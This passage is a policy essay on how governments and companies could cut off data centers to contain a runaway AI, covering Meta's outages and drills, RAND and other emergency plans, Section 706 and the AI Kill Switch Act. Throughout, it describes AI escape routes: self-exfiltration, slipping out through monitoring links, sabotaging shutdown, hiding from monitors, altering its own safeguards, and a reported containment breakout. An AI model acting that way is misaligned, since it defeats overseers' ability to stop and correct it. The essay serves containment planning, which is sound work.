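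The machines kept running. Servers in a full-size Meta region use up to 150 megawatts, according to @Scale's *The Evolution of Disaster Recovery at Meta* (2023), an article from Meta's conference series for engineers. A drop of tens of megawatts is what we would expect if many of those servers were idle but still switched on. An AI training job that needed only the machines and data in one building could probably have continued, but nobody outside could have watched it.

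If operators deliberately isolated a data center, they would want a separate connection to monitor the machines and reverse the cut, but an AI system might be able to get out through it.

### The power to disconnect and the power to refuse

Facebook cut off all its data centers with one command, without needing repair crews or an agreement among suppliers. No carrier or exchange could have done the same. Cogent and other carriers were still connected to Facebook's edge during the outage, but each could have closed only its own links there.

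Whoever can send commands to a private backbone's routers can cut off a data center, or refuse to. If a telephone company had run the links between Facebook's data centers, an official who asked Facebook to cut one off and was refused could have asked the telephone company instead. Because Facebook ran the equipment itself, the official would have had no equally fast alternative.

The outage was an accident, though, so it is weak evidence of how a company would behave in an emergency. Nobody at Facebook had to decide whether to take billions of people offline. The carriers that cut off McColo and the Russian networks took far longer to decide than to disconnect them, and a hyperscaler's managers might hesitate even longer to disconnect their own business. The accident is better evidence of how quickly a disconnection can happen. Medina compares it to a 2019 outage at Google, in which maintenance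 work shut down all the network controllers for one region. Traffic stopped at Google's edge, and recovery took about four hours because engineers needed the broken network to reach the controllers.

A repeat of the 2021 outage at Meta now looks less likely. Meta (2022) introduced BellJar, which tests whether software can restart when almost everything around it has failed. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later incident in which faulty software stopped programs that should have kept running, including part of the system needed to fix it. Meta had been introducing the software in stages, so the fault affected only one data center. Engineers redirected its users elsewhere and used BellJar's tools to restart the system. Google also divides its backbone into separately controlled shards to contain failures.

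On the Express Backbone, Meta also limits how many routers engineers may take out of service at once at a single site. Before software changes how traffic is divided among the planes, it simulates the result and cancels the change if important traffic would run short of capacity. These checks reduce the risk of an accident, but the company still controls the routers. The checks could also slow down a deliberate disconnection, because an order to cut off a data center looks much like the mistakes they are meant to catch. Staff would need a tested way to override them.

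### Cutting off one region on purpose

Meta has much more practice at isolating one site and leaving the rest online than at disconnecting everything, as it did by accident in 2021. It started its disaster program after Hurricane Sandy came within 30 miles of its data center in Ashburn, Virginia, in 2012. It now takes a region offline every quarter, according to @Scale's *Warehouse Disaster Recovery*, and it has also tested disconnecting two regions.

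Before Meta disconnects a region in a planned drill, it moves the region's users and services to other regions and makes sure that those regions have up-to-date copies of the data. Redirecting the work of the data warehouse, which stores information for analysis and AI training, usually takes five minutes or less. In some drills since 2022, Meta has also shut down all of the disconnected region's servers.

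More recently, Meta has cut the power to large data center regions without preparing them first. *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) reports that these regions housed critical storage, AI and data warehouse workloads. Engineers waited a short time, similar to the response time in a real incident, before telling the company's global control systems to stop using the region.

Meta can therefore cut off a region at short notice without bringing down the rest of its network. But the drills aim to keep services running, while an operator containing an AI system might want to stop its work. Moving that work to a healthy region before the cut would spread the problem, and automatic recovery could restart it elsewhere afterward. The operator would have to skip the move and block the automatic recovery.

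### What it costs to reconnect

The 2021 outage cost Facebook an estimated $60 million to $100 million in revenue, according to ThousandEyes. Madory puts the loss to users at 1.2 trillion person-minutes, but this treats all 3.5 billion users as if they would otherwise have used Facebook's services for the entire outage.

Restarting even one region can go badly. In July 2015, Meta expected a drill to take part of its data warehouse offline for four hours. A hidden dependency between regions caused the whole warehouse to fail, and full recovery took four weeks. In an early test of a planned shutdown, the software that was shutting down other programs responded to its own shutdown signal and stopped before it had finished.

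Restarting a region that has lost power is especially complicated because millions of services have to start and find each other. Some of the programs that start others may themselves need something that isn't running yet. Meta now checks new software for these circular dependencies before releasing it, and has built a recovery kit to break any it misses.

Meta also keeps spare computers in its other regions so that they can take over when one fails. This costs money all year, but it makes isolating a single region much less disruptive. If two regions are down, the spare capacity isn't enough, according to @Scale, and Meta has to turn off less important features, delay some jobs or reject some requests. A company in Meta's position might therefore agree fairly readily to isolate one region on a warning that could be false, but it would probably want much stronger evidence before disconnecting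 several.

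## Emergency plans and shutdown orders

Meta's drills depend on managers who want to cut off a region. An emergency plan also has to cover a company that refuses to act or has lost control of its own machines. Researchers published several plans for a runaway AI in 2025 and 2026. Most involve disconnecting something from a network, but they rarely specify who would do it. American law gives the president an old wartime power over communication lines, and a bill in Congress would let the government order AI companies to shut down their models.

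### Shutting down the whole internet

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organization RAND, Vermeer (2025) considered an AI that had spread around the world, or soon would, and threatened the survival of the US government and large numbers of people. He looked for responses with global reach that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. One was to shut down the internet so that the AI's copies could not spread further or coordinate, but he concluded that this would probably not work.

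He deliberately left out "more-localized technical options", such as dividing up networks or cutting the power to data centers, and wrote that these are probably critical parts of an overall strategy. His pessimism is therefore about the internet as a whole, and leaves open whether a government could isolate one data center, or ten, before the AI had spread.

The paper examines what would happen if the U.S. government shut down the largest carriers, the domain name system or the internet exchanges. Vermeer thinks nearly everything would become unreachable if all the largest carriers withdrew their routes at once. But nobody publishes an official list of these carriers, and most are probably based outside the United States. The government would need control of nearly all of them at the same time. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might automatically reverse it, and a capable AI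 might find paths through smaller and private networks.

Even if every large carrier cooperated, the effect on a hyperscaler would probably be smaller than Vermeer suggests, because Google could still reach most networks without those carriers in Arnold and colleagues' simulations.

The Domain Name System (DNS) looks easier for Washington to control because nine of the 12 organizations that run the 13 root servers at the top of it have their headquarters in the United States. The others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, the 12 organizations keep nearly 2,000 copies of these servers around the world, and many other DNS servers store the information they need locally. Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail only about a day after the root servers were shut down. He calls DNS "a solution to a human problem", since software can connect to a numerical address without looking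 up a name. Losing DNS might therefore hurt the people fighting the AI more than the AI.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough, but Vermeer thinks it couldn't be done quickly enough to help. He cites counts of more than 1,500 active internet exchanges and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Thousands of people would have to disconnect cables at hundreds of sites, with nearly every country's agreement.

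Vermeer thinks that closing the top 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. That estimate is probably too high. He relies partly on a 2016 estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all traffic passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, a share that can't be right today. The French data on exchanges also suggest that the closures would disrupt a much smaller share of traffic.

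His final objection is stronger. Even if a government somehow closed all the exchanges, it would still have to deal with "massive amounts of private peering infrastructure", including large content companies' private interconnects, fiber and undersea cables, which are the main network for a hyperscaler.

Once a shutdown had contained the AI, people would still have to find and remove every copy, and organize that work without the internet.

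### Plans to isolate data centers

Other plans include the local measures that Vermeer left out. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran that year. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

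The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. They therefore looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense in every case, such as isolating any data centers the attacker might have compromised.

They don't seem to have settled who would isolate the data centers, or from what. When they discussed shutting down robots and utility control systems, they said the government was poorly equipped to do it and would need help from the companies that make and run them. The same is probably true of data centers. Participants in one exercise also pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet infrastructure. If so, officials might have trouble reaching the companies they needed.

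These were two-hour discussions, so they are decent evidence of what officials would ask for in a crisis, but not of anyone's ability to deliver it.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) say that AI developers should prepare "rapid and flexible" containment measures. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of a lot of resources before anyone notices.

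*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) has the most detailed scheme. For a minor incident, the response stays within a single data center, and the developer may be able to handle it without outside help. For a more serious one, authorities shut down groups of machines or entire cloud regions and cut network connections. If humanity's control of its own future is at stake, they shut down the power grid and other critical infrastructure, and accept catastrophic harm to the public.

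Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the middle level assumes the AI depends on "infrastructure authorities can access and control". He advises planners to check this assumption, because an AI that resists might have spread to home computers and other devices. But the assumption could also fail while the AI is still inside a hyperscaler's buildings, because officials may know where those buildings are but not control the routers.

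Isolating data centers would be most useful during what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", a short period in which a capable AI has escaped human control but still depends on computers that people can identify. With a fast connection and somewhere else to run, the AI could end this period within minutes by copying itself out. An emergency plan would therefore probably fail if officials first had to look up which carriers serve the site.

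For accidents, such as many AI agents setting off a chain reaction, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. A circuit breaker that fails should leave the system disconnected, but Google's backbone keeps traffic flowing when its controllers fail. A circuit breaker would therefore need to be separate from the ordinary controls, and engineers would have to accept some outages from false alarms.

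The broad agreement among these plans is weaker evidence than it looks, because they come from a small circle of people. Vermeer also coauthored the exercise report, and Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper.

### A wartime power over wires

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606) is the closest thing the United States has to a general power to disconnect networks. The president can close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public peril, a disaster or "other national emergency", but can close wire facilities only after proclaiming "a state or threat of war involving the United States".

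After proclaiming a war or threat of war, the president can close "any facility or station for wire communication" and have its equipment removed if he considers it necessary for national security and defense. He can also put a government department in control of the facility, with compensation for the owners. These powers end no later than six months after the war or threat ends, and Congress can vote to end them sooner.

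Fiber almost certainly counts as wire. The U.S. *Communications Act of 1934* defines wire communication as sending signals "by aid of wire, cable, or other like connection", and includes the facilities and equipment that go with it. The president couldn't avoid the narrower trigger for wire by calling a fiber laser a radio device, because the power to close devices other than radio stations stops at 100 gigahertz, and the light in long-distance fiber has about 2,000 times that frequency.

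A private backbone probably falls under the wire power too, because Congress did not limit the closing power to carriers. It did include that limit in another part of section 706, which lets the president give important messages priority with "any carrier subject to this chapter". The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941), the report that recommended the wire power eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, supports this reading. The committee noted that companies "engaged in other businesses" owned thousands of miles of wire facilities and were not common carriers, which describes Google's position today fairly well. It gave the number of such companies as a reason for letting the president act at once, without negotiating contracts or getting their assent.

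Several people who know the law well think it covers the internet. In Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat*, former FCC chairman Tom Wheeler reads it as covering telephone and internet networks. In *The Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a summary of a bill to limit the power, Rep. Eshoo's office accepts that nobody can shut down the whole internet but warns that a president might order internet providers to stop operating indefinitely.

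The law professor Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, is less sure. He asks whether the statute's wording or other principles might limit the power, and connects the question to a long dispute over how much authority the FCC has over the internet. If the FCC has broad authority, the president might have broad emergency powers.

Someone who thinks the FCC has little authority over private networks could argue that the president therefore has little too. I find that argument weaker for the power to close a facility than for the power to change the rules it operates under, because the law refers to the FCC's rules only when it grants the power to change rules.

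Opderbeck also quotes a Senate committee that in 2010 understood section 706 to let the president take over wire communications and "shut a network down". But the committee doubted that he could order "a lesser action", such as blocking one piece of malicious traffic, or give orders to a company outside the communications sector, such as a power plant.

Both doubts matter for a data center. The president could probably close the cable entrances of one building, since each is a facility for wire communication. The president might instead order Google to keep the building online but change its router settings so that it could reach only Google's monitoring staff. That looks more like the lesser action the committee was unsure about. If section 706 doesn't cover electricity companies, it leaves out the supplier with the most direct control over the machines.

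The legal trigger for using the Act is another obstacle. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't define war or national emergency in a way that would constrain a president. A president could probably proclaim a threat of war if a foreign government had released the AI. That claim would be much harder to defend if the AI came from an American company and had no country behind it, although a court might hesitate to block the proclamation during a crisis.

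Nobody has tested these readings. Section 706 "has not been directly applied to the internet", as the FCC's Jessica Rosenworcel said in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Peters and Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Unplug Internet 'Kill Switch'* describes a proposal to remove the president's shutdown power from the law. The bill in Eshoo's summary would keep the power, but an order would lapse 48 hours after the president notified Congress unless three-fifths of each chamber approved it.

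Section 706 also doesn't specify how anyone would close a facility. Presidents have delegated the power to the director of the White House's science and technology office, which has no repair crews. The statute mentions the armed forces only to let the president use them against people who obstruct communications.

During the First World War, Woodrow Wilson used an earlier law to take control of the country's telephone and telegraph systems. In a proclamation of July 22, 1918, he put the postmaster general in charge of them from the end of the month, but told the companies' managers and employees to keep running them. The government took legal control but relied on the companies' staff, and it would probably have to do the same with a private backbone. A company that willfully disobeyed an order under section 706 could be fined up to $5,000, while an individual could go to prison.

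### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. MacKenzie writes in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* that the bill followed an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of containment during internal tests and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MacKenzie's organization campaigns for AI regulation and supports the bill.

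Lieu also cites an export control directive that the Commerce Department issued the previous month, on June 12. The department issued it because officials thought the safeguards on Anthropic's two most powerful models couldn't prevent catastrophic cyberattacks, and it led to both models going offline. In Lieu's view, Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument" that offered no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown.

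Lieu's July 13 draft of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated ten days before the bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, applies to any "covered entity". This is a company that operates a powerful AI system or a product containing one, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue. A system counts as powerful if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

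These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. The department would also consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or switching to an earlier version.

The Department of Homeland Security could order the company to respond proportionately if the secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown or hiding its actions from a monitoring system. Unintended behavior counts if it kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. A "loss-of-control scenario" also counts, and the draft defines that broadly enough to include an AI changing its own safety restrictions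 without permission.

That breadth is useful because this part of the bill gives the secretary no power to act on a danger before it causes an incident. But the government might find out about an incident late, since a company would have up to 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it.

The draft may also not have covered the kind of event that prompted it, because it excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that its models were undergoing a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. The government could have answered that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that an attack on another company does not. A company that had never offered the model to anyone else might also fall outside the definition of a covered entity.

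A company that objected to an order would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The maximum penalty for disobeying an emergency order would be $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. The government could impose either penalty only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the higher rate, a year of defiance would cost $7.3 billion, so a company whose model brought in more than that in a year could take in more than it was fined. The government could also sue, and a company that defied a judge would face much more serious consequences.

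The bill never mentions carriers, exchanges, data centers or isolation from a network. An order "may include" the listed actions, so the secretary could perhaps tell a covered hyperscaler to disconnect one of its own buildings. But only the covered entity would have to obey. The bill gives the government no power to order a carrier to unplug a fiber or to order an access network to block an address.

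The U.S. House lists the bill as H.R. 9917. On August 6, Lieu said "we need to get this bill across the finish line this year" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill appears not to have advanced since its introduction. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### A model in another company's cloud

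Suppose the bill has become law, and an AI lab rents machines in three of a cloud company's data centers. The lab's model earned $4 billion last year. On Monday at noon, the secretary determines that the model is copying itself without permission and orders the lab to shut it down.

If the lab wants to shut down the model but the model has locked out the lab's engineers, the lab can ask the cloud company to turn off the machines. The cloud company owns them and can normally do this without the lab's software, so the problem might be over within minutes. It would take longer if the model had also interfered with the cloud company's controls, or if the lab had lost track of which machines the model was using.

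Suppose the lab thinks the secretary is wrong and refuses. It has until Wednesday at noon to ask for reconsideration, and if it waits until then, the secretary has until the following Monday at noon to reply. Seven days of maximum penalties would total $140 million, while the model would bring in about $77 million in that time. The lab is losing money by refusing, but it won't owe any of the penalty until after a hearing, and the model is still running.

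The government's next step would be to approach the cloud company, which might not have to do anything:

| Company | What it could do | Could the secretary order it to act? |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Shut down the model, or ask the cloud company to turn off the machines | Yes |
| The cloud company, if it only rents out machines | Turn off the machines or disconnect the buildings | Probably not |
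| The cloud company, if it also earned $500 million selling access to the model | The same | Probably |
| Carriers with fiber into the buildings | Disconnect that fiber | No |
| The electricity supplier | Cut off the power | No |

The answers for the cloud company depend on unclear wording. A company that only rents out machines doesn't obviously "operate" the model or offer it to anyone. If it resells the model through its own service, it does both, but it still has to meet the revenue test. A company that made $400 million from reselling the model would fall short, unless the rent it collects from the lab also counts as revenue "from such technology".

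Google would almost certainly be a covered entity because of its own models. The secretary might argue that this is enough to order Google to shut down a tenant's model, since the bill allows orders to "the covered entity at issue" and doesn't explicitly require the model to be that company's own. But the bill only requires companies to maintain the ability to shut down "a covered technology of such covered entity", so Google could reply that a tenant's model is not its responsibility.

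The cloud company would probably help even without a legal order. Cloud contracts usually let the company suspend a customer that endangers others, and few executives would want to explain why they kept the machines running. But the lab might be the company's largest customer and might threaten to sue. A legal order would protect the cloud company from that lawsuit, as it would protect a carrier that disconnected leased fiber. The bill could provide this protection by letting the secretary give orders to whoever owns the machines.

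If the cloud company also refused, the government could ask a court to order it to cooperate, which might take days. The government could use Section 706 only if the president proclaimed a threat of war.

### Should the government have its own way to disconnect a data center?

One argument for relying on orders to companies is that companies can act quickly and precisely. Facebook's accidental outage showed how quickly a company can disconnect its data centers, and Meta's regional drills show how precisely it can do so. A company's engineers know which machines run the model, and they can cut a building off from the public internet while keeping a connection to monitor it. Officials outside the building would probably have to disconnect everything, including services unrelated to the AI.

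Anthropic's response to the June directive is also some evidence that AI companies obey government orders. Its models went offline even though the government was using a trade law in a way Lieu considers improvised. But this was one case, and there is no indication that the models were resisting.

An attacker who got control of a government switch could take down hospitals and banks, and a president could misuse it. Eshoo's office calls the shutdown of a communications network "an extraordinary infringement of rights". Participants in two of the RAND exercises worried about security and civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into many networked products.

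The main counterargument is that orders are least dependable in the worst emergencies. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the possibility that an AI might sabotage its own shutdown or hide from the system meant to stop it by ordering the same company to try again. If the AI has compromised the company's controls, the managers may be willing to obey but unable to. They might even report that they have shut the model down while a copy is running somewhere they haven't looked. The bill requires the government to check, but only after the company confirms that it has complied.

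The fallback for a large AI data center could be on site rather than a switch in Washington. It could consist of a locked room where the fibers enter the building, a way to cut the electricity and backup power by hand, and a few trained people with the keys. Gruetzemacher recommends something similar for power stations, with a physical shutdown that nobody can override through a computer and a restart that needs more than one person. Neither a remote attacker nor an official acting alone could use such a system.

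The fallback would work only for sites that officials had prepared. They would need to know every fiber into the building, including any that belongs to a tenant, and update the plan whenever someone installed a new one. Preparing every data center in the country would be very expensive, but the largest models need many specialized machines, so the list of priority sites might be fairly short. The fallback would do little if the AI had already copied itself to ordinary computers elsewhere.

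I think the government should first order the company to cut off the data center, and keep a way to physically disconnect the largest sites as a fallback. The fallback would also make companies more likely to obey, because they would gain very little by refusing if they expected officials to disconnect the building within the hour. The government already requires some of this preparation for Google and Meta's shared Pacific cable. Congress could require the same of the owners of large AI data centers, with a deadline much shorter than the cable's 24 hours and regular drills to show they can meet it.
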